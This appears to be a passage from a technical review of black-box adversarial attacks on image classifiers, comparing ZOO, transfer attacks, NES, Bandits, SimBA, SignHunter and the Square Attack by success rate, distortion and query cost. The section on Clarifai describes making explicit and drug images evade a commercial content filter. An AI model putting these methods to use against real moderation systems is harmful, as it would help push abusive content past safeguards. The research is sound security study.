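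The substitute had the same architecture as the target. Its training started from 150 test images and went through five rounds of augmentation. Chen and colleagues then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, using an ε of 0.4, and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, using a κ of 20. ZOO and the white-box attack used a κ of 0.

MNIST:

| Attack | Untargeted success | Mean L2 | Time per attack | Targeted success | Mean L2 | Time per attack |
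|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 1.48 | 0.48 min | 100% | 2.01 | 0.53 min |
| ZOO with Adam | 100% | 1.50 | 1.38 min | 98.9% | 1.99 | 1.62 min |
| ZOO-Newton | 100% | 1.52 | 2.75 min | 98.9% | 2.06 | 2.06 min |
| Substitute, Carlini and Wagner | 33.3% | 3.61 | 0.76 min | 26.7% | 5.27 | 0.80 min |
| Substitute, fast gradient sign | 40.6% | not given | 0.002 s | 7.5% | not given | 0.002 s |

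CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Untargeted success | Mean L2 | Time per attack | Targeted success | Mean L2 | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.18 | 0.20 min | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 min |
| ZOO with Adam | 100% | 0.20 | 3.43 min | 96.8% | 0.40 | 3.95 min |
| ZOO-Newton | 100% | 0.24 | 4.41 min | 97.0% | 0.54 | 4.40 min |
| Substitute, Carlini and Wagner | 25.3% | 2.97 | 0.47 min | 5.3% | 5.74 | 0.49 min |
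| Substitute, fast gradient sign | 76.1% | not given | 0.005 s | 11.5% | not given | 0.005 s |

The comparison with the white-box attack is the most convincing, because both attacks minimise the same function on the same network, but the white-box attack has exact gradients and ZOO has only scores. ZOO's average untargeted distortion was 1% higher than the white-box attack's on MNIST and 11% higher on CIFAR-10, so an attacker with enough queries loses little by not having the gradient. On targeted MNIST, ZOO's average distortion was slightly lower than the white-box attack's, but that average excludes the 1.1% of ZOO's attacks that failed.

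The fast gradient sign results are hard to compare with the others because the distortion budget was so large. An ε of 0.4 allows an L2 distortion of up to 11 on MNIST and 22 on CIFAR-10, about 110 times ZOO's untargeted average there. Chen and colleagues attribute the method's better success rates to its much larger changes. Its targeted success rate of 11.5% on CIFAR-10 is about what chance would give, since one in nine altered images, or 11.1%, would match the attacker's choice if each received a random wrong label.

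ZOO was slower per image, but the transfer attack also required training the substitute, which took 6.2 minutes on MNIST and 7.8 on CIFAR-10. For all 200 untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, ZOO needed about 11.4 hours and Carlini and Wagner's attack on the substitute about 1.7 hours, including training. On MNIST the totals were 4.6 and 2.6 hours. The target ran on the researchers' own hardware, where ZOO could send its queries in batches. The added delay of a remote service would slow ZOO much more than the transfer attack.

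### Inception-v3

For the untargeted test on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used 150 photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly. ZOO searched only the 32 by 32 space and stopped after 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes. They fixed c at 10 because trying several values would have taken too long.

ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the photographs with an average L2 distortion of 1.20, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them with an average of 0.37. In the linear approximation, this 3.2-fold difference would be expected if the small space held about a tenth of the squared length of the gradient. ZOO also updated each number only about 62 times, so the small space may not be the only cause.

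Chen and colleagues ran no transfer attack on Inception-v3, and their results table lists "N.A." for the substitute. They argued that a substitute for such a large network would also have to be large and would need a huge amount of data augmentation. That is a reasonable objection to training a substitute from queries, but an attacker could also have used an ImageNet network that someone else had already trained.

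Liu and colleagues had run transfer attacks on ImageNet in 2016, though not against Inception-v3. Their four-network ensembles reached untargeted success rates of 94% to 100% at a root mean square distortion of about 17. ZOO's distortion of 1.20 is about 0.6 on the same scale. Transfer attacks could therefore already match ZOO's success rate on ImageNet, but with changes nearly 30 times larger.

The targeted test used one image, the bagel photograph on which the untargeted attack had failed. The target class was "grand piano", which started with a probability of 0.0006%. ZOO enlarged its search space to 64 by 64 at iteration 2,000 and to 128 by 128 at iteration 10,000. It first reached the target class at iteration 15,227 and used the rest of its 20,000 iterations to reduce the distortion. The attack took about 260 minutes.

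Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with one technique removed each time:

| Version | First success (iteration) | Final L2 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.43 | 11.7 |
| No gradual enlargement | never | none | 62.4 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.63 | 13.2 |
| No reset of Adam | 15,227 | 3.48 | 12.1 |

The reset clears Adam's running averages at the first success. Without it, old slopes keep pushing the image further into the chosen class when the attack should be reducing distortion. Gradual enlargement mattered most. The initial log-score gap of about 12 contributed about 120 to the loss at c = 10, and without gradual enlargement the loss was still 62.4 after 20,000 iterations.

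A single image is not enough to measure a success rate. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports a later test of ZOO's released code on 100 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target classes. ZOO succeeded on 78% of the photographs, with an average L2 distortion of 3.43 and about 2.1 million queries per image.

### Why the substitute did badly

Chen and colleagues argued that ZOO outperforms the substitute because it avoids transferability loss and inherits the strength of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The second reason cannot explain the gap when the attack on the substitute was also Carlini and Wagner's.

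Transferability loss was probably large. With the target's own gradient, the average MNIST image needed a distortion of 1.48. In the linear approximation, a change of 3.61 in another direction makes the target misclassify such an image if that direction's alignment with the gradient is at least 1.48/3.61, or 0.41. The transfer attack failed on two thirds of the MNIST images, so the alignment was probably below 0.41 for most of them. On CIFAR-10, an alignment of 0.06 would have been enough, but the attack still failed on three quarters of the images. The substitute's gradients evidently aligned poorly with the target's, as the paper's explanation requires.

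Other surrogates might do better. This one shared the target's architecture, which should have helped. In a test with an ε of 0.4, Papernot and colleagues found that 75.7% of the examples from a substitute with the target's architecture transferred, compared with 43% to 66% for other architectures. In the 2017 comparison, Chen and colleagues got only 40.6% with the same method, the same ε and a shared architecture. Both substitutes started from 150 MNIST images, but the target networks and training details differed, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

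A small training set was probably a much bigger handicap. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks of the same design, each on half of the training data, and crafted examples on one to fool the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at a κ of about 20. Chen and colleagues used the same attack, κ and network design, but their substitute started from 150 images instead of tens of thousands, and their success rates were 33.3% and 26.7%. Most of the gap in success rate on MNIST therefore seems to come from the quality of the substitute rather than from the use of a second model.

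The loss from transfer can disappear when the substitute is a near-perfect copy of the target. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack that queries the target to recover a network computing the same function, apart from rounding errors. Adversarial examples from these copies transferred 100% of the time, at an L-infinity distortion of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

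The confidence setting complicates the comparison of distortion. ZOO could stop when the chosen class barely won. In the bagel example, "grand piano" finished first with a probability of just over 0.6%. The attack on the substitute had to continue until the wrong class was far ahead. If the substitute's margin is m, the linear approximation says that a κ of 20 multiplies the distortion by

(m + 20) / m

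With a margin of 14, this is 2.4, which matches the ratio of the transfer attack's average distortion to the white-box attack's on untargeted MNIST. The confidence setting could therefore account for all of the extra distortion there, although Chen and colleagues don't report the substitute's margins. On untargeted CIFAR-10 the ratio was 16.5, which would require an average margin of only 1.3, so something else probably contributed, such as a substitute with smaller gradients.

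Lowering κ would not have made the transfer attack competitive. *EAD* (2017), which shares authors with the ZOO paper, tested transfer from an ordinary MNIST network to one protected by defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely transferred at a κ of 0, and its success rate peaked at nearly 88% at a κ of 40. *TREND* (2020) likewise found that raising κ from 0 to 30 improved transfer but increased both L2 and L-infinity distortion. Transfer attackers need some extra confidence because they can't see the target's margin, so part of the added distortion is a real disadvantage of transfer.

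How much is unclear, because Chen and colleagues tried only one value of κ. A higher value might have raised both the success rate and the distortion, but according to *EAD*, a very large κ can lower success because the optimiser may fail to find an example that meets it. Chen and colleagues give success rates only on the target, so some attacks may have failed on the substitute itself.

### Queries

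The two attacks also used very different numbers of queries. A full ZOO run on MNIST takes 3,000 iterations, each estimating the gradient at 128 coordinates with two queries per coordinate, for a total of 768,000 queries. The example commands in IBM's released code, *ZOO-Attack*, try nine values of c, which would take 6.9 million queries if no run stopped early. On CIFAR-10, the limit is 256,000 queries per run, or 2.3 million for all nine.

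Most attacks stop well before that. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* reports a rerun of the code in which untargeted attacks averaged 107,264 queries on MNIST and 208,384 on CIFAR-10, and targeted attacks averaged 128,768 and 230,912. The target networks differed from those of 2017, so these figures are only a rough guide to the original experiment.

The paper's description of the substitute is enough to work out its total. Chen and colleagues adapted a tutorial program for the attack by Papernot and colleagues. In a public copy, cleverhans-lab's *mnist_blackbox.py*, the first 150 images keep their correct labels from the dataset and the target labels only the new images in each round. Five rounds produce 4,800 training images and take

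150 + 300 + 600 + 1,200 + 2,400 = 4,650 queries

If "five" is the program's setting, which also counts the first round of training, there were only four rounds of augmentation and 2,250 queries. The table uses the higher figure.

| Untargeted attacks on MNIST | Queries for one image | Queries for 200 images |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 4,650 | 4,650 |
| ZOO, average in the 2020 rerun | 107,264 | 21 million |
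| ZOO, one full run per image | 768,000 | 154 million |
| ZOO, nine full runs per image | 6.9 million | 1.4 billion |

Going by the rerun, ZOO used about 23 times as many queries as the substitute for one image and about 4,600 times as many for 200 images. It probably also got more information from each query, because it used the score of every class, while the tutorial program discards the target's probabilities and keeps only the top label. Later score-based attacks used considerably fewer queries. *AutoZOOM* (2018), for example, replaced ZOO's coordinate-wise estimates with estimates along random directions.

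Extra queries alone might not have made the substitute much better. *PRADA* (2018) repeated Papernot and colleagues' method on MNIST with up to 102,400 queries, about as many as ZOO used on one image in the rerun. With the original training settings, the success rate of transferred examples did not rise sharply as the number of queries grew. *PRADA* then tuned the learning rate and training time by cross-validation and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Transferred examples then succeeded more often even before any augmentation, and their success rate rose rapidly after the seventh round. These settings also worked better than copying the target's own settings. With a similar number of queries and better training, the substitute might have come much closer to ZOO's success rate.

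## Gradient estimation and transfer at the same perturbation budget, 2018

The ZOO experiments compared attacks that changed images by very different amounts, and the substitute had little training data. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) ran a fairer test in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. They used score-based and transfer attacks on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks under the same L-infinity budget, with surrogates trained on the same datasets as the targets. The score-based attack still succeeded more often, with less L2 distortion. The gap was small for untargeted attacks when the surrogate resembled the target, and much wider for targeted attacks. The score-based attack sometimes lost its advantage when the attacker made few queries.

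### Fast gradient sign without the gradient

The gradient estimation attack uses the fast gradient sign method with a central-difference estimate instead of the exact gradient, and takes the margin in log scores as the loss. The estimate requires two queries per pixel value, so the single-step attack takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. An untargeted attacker needs only the probabilities of the two most likely classes.

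The iterative attack takes smaller steps and estimates the gradient again before each one. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit. On MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues used an ε of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale and 40 steps of 0.01, for 62,720 queries. On CIFAR-10, they used an ε of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and 10 steps of 1, for 61,440 queries.

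The attack depends on a suitable loss. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, which uses only the log probability of the correct class. When that probability is close to 1, changing one pixel often leaves the computed loss unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero. The margin loss is less prone to this problem because it also includes the runner-up's tiny probability, which computers store with much finer resolution. With cross-entropy, the iterative untargeted attack succeeded on 75.0% of MNIST images and 62.0% of CIFAR-10 images. Transfer attacks with the same loss reached 89.8% and 99.0%, so the poor choice of loss reversed the ranking.

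A service can cause the same problem by rounding its scores. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities to two decimal places, even the iterative attacks succeeded at most 28.0% of the time.

### The cost of using fewer queries

Bhagoji and colleagues tried two ways of cutting the number of queries. One was random grouping, in which the attacker divides the pixel values into random groups, raises and lowers all the values in a group together to estimate their average slope, and uses that average for each of them. If two values have slopes of 3 and −1, the average is 1, so the attacker moves both in the same direction, which is right for the first value but wrong for the second. With groups of eight, the attacker needs an eighth of the queries. However, if the slopes are independent and follow a bell curve, each step lowers the margin by only 1/√8, or about 35%, as much as a step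 using exact slopes would, in the linear approximation.

The other method uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much a set of images varies along them. The attacker measures slopes only along the first 100 components for MNIST and the first 400 for CIFAR-10. Unlike the basic attack, this method requires a set of images similar to the training data.

The table gives success rates for single-step attacks on two networks, Model A (MNIST) and ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10). The white-box figures and some of the others come from *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a longer early version of the study.

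| Single-step attack | Queries, MNIST / CIFAR-10 | MNIST untargeted | MNIST targeted | CIFAR-10 untargeted | CIFAR-10 targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | none | 90.1% | 30.1% | 86.8% | 23.5% |
| Gradient estimation, every value | 1,568 / 6,144 | 92.9% | 29.9% | 86.0% | 23.0% |
| Gradient estimation, principal components | 200 / 800 | 88.1% | 23.2% | 66.9% | 21.0% |
| Gradient estimation, groups of eight | 196 / 768 | 61.5% | 15.9% | 66.8% | 19.0% |
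| Transfer, one surrogate | none | 80.8% | 18.3% | 76.6% | 15.8% |
| Transfer, two surrogates | none | 89.8% | 23.0% | not given | not given |

Estimating the slope along every input dimension gave nearly the same success rate as the white-box attack. On untargeted MNIST, estimating slopes only along principal components lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points, and estimating them over random groups of dimensions lowered it by 31. On untargeted CIFAR-10, both methods lowered it by about 19 points, and the transfer attack did better than either. A good surrogate model can therefore give a better attack direction than several hundred score queries.

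### Iterative attacks on ordinary networks

Repeating the gradient estimate made up for most of these drops. The next two tables cover iterative attacks. For transfer attacks, they show the better result from the two loss functions.

MNIST, Model A, ε = 0.3:

| Iterative attack | Queries per image | Untargeted success | Mean L2 | Targeted success | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | none | 100% | 2.1 | 99.6% | 2.7 |
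| Gradient estimation, every value | 62,720 | 100% | 2.1 | 99.7% | 2.7 |
| Gradient estimation, 100 components | 8,000 | 99.9% | 2.5 | 96.2% | 3.3 |
| Gradient estimation, groups of eight | about 8,000 | 98.4% | 1.9 | 73.8% | 2.5 |
| Transfer, one surrogate | none | 89.8% | 4.75 | 54.5% | 4.6 |
| Transfer, two surrogates | none | 97.1% | 4.9 | 76.7% | 4.8 |

CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, ε = 8, with L2 on the 0 to 255 scale:

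| Iterative attack | Queries per image | Untargeted success | Mean L2 | Targeted success | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | none | 100% | 66.1 | 100% | 89.5 |
| Gradient estimation, every value | 61,440 | 100% | 65.7 | 100% | 89.5 |
| Gradient estimation, 400 components | about 8,000 | 98.0% | 140.7 | 81.0% | 222.8 |
| Gradient estimation, groups of eight | 7,680 | 99.0% | 80.5 | 97.0% | 126.1 |
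| Transfer, one surrogate | none | 99.0% | 275.4 | 80.3% | 242.6 |

ZOO's finding that score-based attacks succeed more often than transfer attacks also holds at equal perturbation budgets, but the gap for untargeted attacks is far smaller than it was in 2017. Transfer attacks from two good surrogates came within 3 percentage points of the score-based attack's success rate on MNIST, and those from one surrogate came within a point on CIFAR-10. For targeted attacks, the best transfer results were 23 points behind on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

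An ε of 0.3 is a large budget on MNIST, so some of the untargeted success is weak evidence for the effectiveness of either method. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried shifting each image along the difference between the average images of two classes, which needs no queries or surrogate. This fooled Model A 44.8% of the time and another MNIST network, Model D, 97.1%.

The targeted results depend on how the attacker reduces the number of queries. On MNIST, random grouping did slightly worse than transfer from two surrogates, while principal components did much better. On CIFAR-10, principal components did about as well as transfer, and random grouping did much better than both. This is probably because 100 components capture most of what matters in an image of a digit, while 400 leave out much of what matters in a colour photograph. The components are fixed, so taking more steps cannot recover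 the part of the gradient outside them, whereas random groups can change from one step to the next.

Transfer attacks have also improved since 2018. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) rescaled the image in varying ways while attacking one surrogate and reached an average targeted success rate of 83.0% on ImageNet-type images at ε = 16/255.

The score-based attack also caused less L2 distortion in untargeted attacks, by a factor of about two on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. Each average includes the failed attacks, so it does not favour the attack that fails more often. But much of the difference comes from when the attacks stop changing the image. With the margin as its loss, an iterative attack need not change the image further once the network misclassifies it. White-box attacks of this kind on the surrogates averaged only 1.6 on MNIST and 75.4 on CIFAR-10. The examples that Bhagoji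 and colleagues transferred from those surrogates, made with the same loss, averaged 4.75 and 275.6, so they evidently went well past the surrogates' decision boundaries.

Differences of a point or two in success rate on CIFAR-10 mean little. The early version of the paper reports testing iterative attacks on 100 images and the conference version reports 1,000, yet many of the success rates are identical. The untargeted rates also count images that the network misclassified before the attack. For ResNet-32, these were 7.6% of the test set.

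Bhagoji and colleagues also compared their attack with ZOO on Model A. ZOO succeeded on every image, with a lower average L2 distortion of 1.5 untargeted and 2.1 targeted, as expected because it minimises L2. Bhagoji and colleagues say their query-reduced attack needs 192 times fewer queries for similar success. They based that ratio on about 1.5 million queries for ZOO, but their results table lists 770,000, which would make it 96. Success rates were similar only for untargeted attacks, since targeted attacks with random grouping reached the chosen class 73.8% of the time.

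### Targets unlike the surrogate

Transfer was much less reliable when the target differed more from the surrogate. The CIFAR-10 surrogate was ResNet-28-10, a wider relative of ResNet-32. Its adversarial examples fooled ResNet-32 99.0% of the time, but fooled a simpler convolutional network at most 37.7% of the time. That network already misclassified 18.6% of unaltered images. Targeted transfer to it succeeded at most 5.9% of the time. Untargeted gradient estimation attacks fooled the same network 100% of the time, and targeted ones up to 99.0%.

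Adding surrogates did not always help. The target, Model A, has convolutional layers, as do the two surrogates in the MNIST table. When Bhagoji and colleagues added Model D, which has none, the success rate of the iterative untargeted attack fell from 95.0% to 73.5% with cross-entropy loss, but only from 97.1% to 94.4% with the margin loss. A transfer attacker who knows nothing about the target's design can't tell in advance which set of surrogates will work.

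### Adversarially trained networks

Bhagoji and colleagues also trained versions of Model A and ResNet-32 on adversarial examples in three ways. The first used single-step examples made on the network itself. The second, ensemble adversarial training, added examples made on other networks. The third used iterative examples. The table gives untargeted success rates for iterative attacks, and its fourth column shows the better of the two reduction methods.

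| Target and training examples | White-box | Gradient estimation, every value | Gradient estimation, about 8,000 queries | Transfer, one surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single-step | 78.5% | 76.5% | 50.7% | 16.5% |
| MNIST, ensemble | 96.2% | 96.4% | 51.0% | 4.9% |
| MNIST, iterative | 11.0% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, single-step | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 100% | 100% | 90.8% | 15.9% |
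| CIFAR-10, iterative | 57.3% | 54.6% | 51.3% | 22.3% |

Training on single-step or ensemble examples stopped most transfer attacks but left the networks vulnerable to attacks that estimate their gradients. The ensemble-trained MNIST network had the study's widest gap between the two methods' untargeted success rates, at more than 91 percentage points. However, the transfer attacks used ordinary networks as surrogates, and adversarially trained surrogates might have done better. Using fewer queries for gradient estimation also reduced the success rate more on the ensemble-trained network than on the ordinary MNIST network.

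Iterative training worked against both kinds of attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the iteratively trained network misclassified 20.9% of unaltered images. Transfer attacks raised that error rate only slightly, to 22.3%, while gradient estimation more than doubled it.

Targeted score-based attacks were again close to the white-box results. Attacks that measured every slope succeeded on 47.8% of images for the MNIST network trained on single-step examples and 99.5% for the CIFAR-10 network trained the same way. With about 8,000 queries, the best rates were 13.9% on MNIST and 78.2% on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues give no targeted transfer results for these networks.

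Single-step attacks were an exception on the MNIST network trained on single-step examples, where transfer succeeded 14.6% of the time and gradient estimation only 2.8%. This training had made the network's gradient at the original image misleading, a problem known as gradient masking, so a surrogate's gradient was more useful there. The white-box attack did no better than gradient estimation for the same reason. Starting from a randomly altered image raised the success rate of gradient estimation to 32.2%.

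Adversarial training remains effective against transfer attacks. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that the success rate of one strong transfer attack on ImageNet fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target network had a defence from 2020.

### Two attacks on Clarifai

Both kinds of attack also worked on Clarifai, a commercial image classification service whose models and training data the attackers did not know.

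| | Liu and colleagues (transfer) | Bhagoji and colleagues (score-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General image labels | Safe or not safe for work |
| Images | 100 originals, 400 altered versions | 21 |
| Queries while crafting | none | 228 on average for successful attacks |
| Root mean square distortion, 0 to 255 scale | about 17 to 31 | at most 16 |
| Fooled | most untargeted examples; 57% or 76% of targeted ones | 20 of 21 |

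Liu and colleagues made half of their examples on VGG-16 and half on an ensemble of four networks. Clarifai assigned labels unrelated to the original picture to 57% of the targeted examples from VGG-16 and 76% of those from the ensemble. Only 2% and 18%, respectively, received a label close to the target. Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge by eye which labels were close.

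Bhagoji and colleagues collected 30 explicit images, of which Clarifai's filter flagged 21. They attacked those 21 with an ε of 16, random groups of 10,000 pixel values and five steps. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels divides into 20 such groups, so the attack takes about 200 queries. It fooled the filter on 16 images, or 76.2%. They then used smaller groups and more steps on the other five and succeeded on four, which raised the success rate to 95.2%.

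They also attacked Clarifai's content moderation model, which has five categories. One attack used 197 queries to change the label of a photograph of a drug and a syringe from "drug" to "safe". Five other published examples took between 810 and 1,600 queries.

Both experiments show that an attack can work on a commercial service, but they can't show which attack is better, because their tasks, images and definitions of success differ. The filter has only two classes, so the experiment on it can't separately test targeted attacks, where the gap between the methods was widest on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its 20 successes in 21 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%, and the researchers changed the settings after seeing which images had failed.

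It is also unclear how much the scores helped. Under the linear approximation, each estimate made with groups of 10,000 has an alignment of only about 0.01 with the target's gradient, no better than the weakest ImageNet surrogates. Testing random noise of the same size on the 21 images would have shown how easily the filter fails when an attack doesn't use its scores. Bhagoji and colleagues explain that they used scores here because they knew of no easily accessible public dataset on which to train a surrogate for content moderation.

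Small tests on commercial services are still common. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that its attack beat other transfer attacks by at least 5% on 60 images submitted to Baidu's image recognition service. If that means percentage points, a 5% lead is three images.

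## Fewer queries on ImageNet and Google Cloud Vision, 2018 to 2020

Measuring every slope of Inception-v3 once takes 536,406 queries. ZOO's targeted attack averaged about 2.1 million in the later rerun, even though it searched a smaller image. Between 2018 and 2020, better searches and larger allowed changes to the image cut targeted attacks on the same network to a few thousand queries and untargeted ones to a few hundred.

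### Estimating the gradient along random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, replaced the pixel-by-pixel measurements with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. NES tries to raise the average of a function F over a cloud of random noise around the image. In a targeted attack, F is the log probability of the chosen class. The attacker draws k directions δᵢ, each a full-sized image of Gaussian noise, and queries the target on both sides of the current image x:

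ĝ = (1/k) · Σᵢ [(F(x + σδᵢ) − F(x − σδᵢ)) / 2σ] · δᵢ

The bracket is a central difference, so it approximates the slope along δᵢ. The sum weights each direction by its slope. The noise width σ was 0.001. The attacker then takes a step

x ← clip(x + η · sign(ĝ))

where η is 0.01 and "clip" keeps every value within ε of its original. This is projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, with the estimate in place of the gradient. The attack also uses momentum, which carries part of each estimate over to the next step.

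Each gradient estimate took 50 queries, or 25 pairs. The q/d result puts its alignment with the true gradient at only about 0.01. But the median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps, and over that many estimates the random errors largely cancel while the small components along the true gradient add up. A surrogate's errors are more likely to persist from one step to the next.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class and an L-infinity limit of 0.05, and reached the target class on 99.2% of them. The first version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), reports a mean of 24,780 queries, about twice the median, because a few images needed far more queries than the rest. On CIFAR-10, the same attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with a mean of 4,910 queries.

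Ilyas and colleagues say that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation attacks. They did not test it directly against ZOO, because the two attacks measure distortion in different norms. Based on the rerun of ZOO, the ratio of mean query counts is only about 85. Even this comparison favors NES, because its limit allowed a much larger L2 distortion than ZOO's examples had.

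They also contrast NES with Liu and colleagues' low targeted success on Clarifai, a different classifier with different labels. The four-surrogate ensembles that Liu and colleagues tested on ImageNet are a closer comparison. NES succeeded more than twice as often as the best of these ensembles, with less than half the distortion, but it attacked a different network and used thousands of queries per image.

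### Reusing earlier measurements

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, proved that a least-squares estimate, which NES closely approximates, is the best an attacker can do without prior knowledge of the gradient. Any further saving in queries must come from such knowledge, and they found two sources. Gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so averaging the gradient over square tiles preserves much of its direction. Tiles six pixels wide leave only about 7,450 slopes to estimate.

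Their attack keeps a running guess v of the gradient and tests two variations of it at each step:

Δ = [J(x + h(v + δu)) − J(x + h(v − δu))] / hδ · u

v ← v + η · Δ

Here J is the loss the attacker wants to raise, u is a random direction with one value per tile and colour, and h and δ are small numbers. In the linear approximation, v cancels out of the difference, leaving a multiple of the slope along u. The guess v is a running total of the attacker's measurements so far. For L-infinity attacks, a different update keeps each entry of v between −1 and 1. The attacker moves the image a little in the direction of v after every two queries, whereas NES used 100 queries per step in the same L-infinity tests. The method, which later papers call Bandits, is a form of bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the result of the action taken.

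The tests on Inception-v3 were untargeted and allowed at most 10,000 queries per image. At an L-infinity limit of 0.05, NES failed on 22.2% of images. Bandits, which carries its gradient estimate over from step to step, failed on 11.6%, and on 4.6% when it also used tiles. On the images that NES could solve, the mean query count was 1,735 for NES, 1,214 for Bandits without tiles and 703 with them. At an L2 limit of 5, NES failed on 34.4% of images and Bandits with tiles on 15.5%. On VGG-16, however, NES failed less often than Bandits with tiles under L2, 11.6% against 17.2%. The researchers had tuned both methods only on Inception-v3.

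A separate test showed that a rough gradient estimate can be enough at this budget. The researchers gave the attacker the correct gradient signs for a random 20% of pixel values and random signs for the rest. About 60% of the signs were therefore correct, since half of the random ones match by chance. A single step at an ε of 0.05 still fooled the network on more than 60% of images.

### Searching without a gradient estimate

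The attacker may not need to estimate the gradient if a rough direction is enough. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) proposed SimBA in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. In SimBA, the attacker tries a set of perpendicular unit directions one at a time in random order. For each direction q, the attacker first submits x + αq and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise the attacker tries x − αq, keeps that if the probability falls, and drops q if neither works. This takes about 1.4 or 1.5 queries per direction.

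Since the directions are perpendicular, the L2 distortion after T kept changes is exactly

α√T

Guo and colleagues used an α of 0.2, which allows 625 changes within an L2 limit of 5. Halving α allows four times as many changes, each with half the effect, so together they can lower the score about twice as far. SimBA gives every direction the same weight, however steep its slope. If the slopes follow a bell curve, its alignment with the gradient is still about 80% of what it would be if each direction were weighted by its slope.

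The directions can be single pixel values or cosine waves across the image. Of the low-frequency waves that Guo and colleagues sampled, 98% lowered the correct class's probability when either added or subtracted, compared with 73% of pixel values. Using pixel values, untargeted SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images against ResNet-50, with averages of 1,665 queries and an L2 distortion of 3.98. Using waves (SimBA-DCT), it succeeded on 97.8%, with averages of 1,283 queries and a distortion of 3.06. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) reports that a fixed set of directions built from the principal components of gradients did about as well as a well-tuned set of waves.

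Guo and colleagues also report that NES needed 28,174 queries on average in the untargeted test and succeeded only 85.4% of the time. In their harder, targeted test, it needed 20,614 queries and succeeded 98.7% of the time. The untargeted baseline therefore looks too weak, probably because its settings were a poor fit.

SignHunter, from Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), changes every pixel value by the full ε from the start, so it only has to choose the signs. It begins with an arbitrary set of signs and flips them all, keeping the flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far and undoing it otherwise. It then does the same for each half of the values, each quarter and so on. If the loss is linear, a complete pass finds every sign of the gradient and does as well as the fast gradient sign method. A complete pass over an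 Inception-v3 image would take about 536,000 queries, no fewer than measuring the slope for each value separately. Within 10,000 queries, the search gets only partway through the blocks of about 33 values, but it still fooled the network on 98% of images at an ε of 0.05, with a mean of 579 queries.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the fixed blocks. Their L-infinity attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour in each stripe raised or lowered by ε at random. At each step it picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets the change throughout the square to +ε or −ε. The attacker keeps the new image only if

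margin(new image) < margin(best image so far)

and stops when the margin falls below zero. The squares start at about 67 pixels wide on Inception-v3 and shrink on a fixed schedule. Under L2, the attack moves part of the change from one window of the image to another so that the total stays at the limit.

The shape of the change strongly affects how many queries the attack needs. On ResNet-50, it averaged 73 queries with squares and 401 when Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. They explain that the filters in a convolutional network process small square patches, and a compact square completely fills more of these patches than any other shape of the same area.

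SimBA, SignHunter and the Square Attack never compute a full gradient estimate, and the Square Attack measures no slopes at all. Their success suggests that the advantage of score-based attacks comes more from access to the target's scores than from gradient estimation. A test on an adversarially trained MNIST network supports this. The network's gradients are misleading under the L2 norm, and at an L2 limit of 2.5 it still classified 36.0% of images correctly after a white-box attack with 100 random restarts. The Square Attack left only 2.4% correct in a single run. Access to scores does not guarantee success, however. On the same test, Bandits left 32.4% correct, SimBA 75.8% and SignHunter 94.9%.

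### Score queries against transferred examples

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared SignHunter with the best transfer attacks on three networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks come from public contests, whose other entries were transfer attacks that made no queries. The table gives each network's error rate, which includes images it would misclassify without an attack.

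| Target, L-infinity budget | Best transfer attack | SignHunter | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 7.2% | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.6% | 52.8% | 55.3% |
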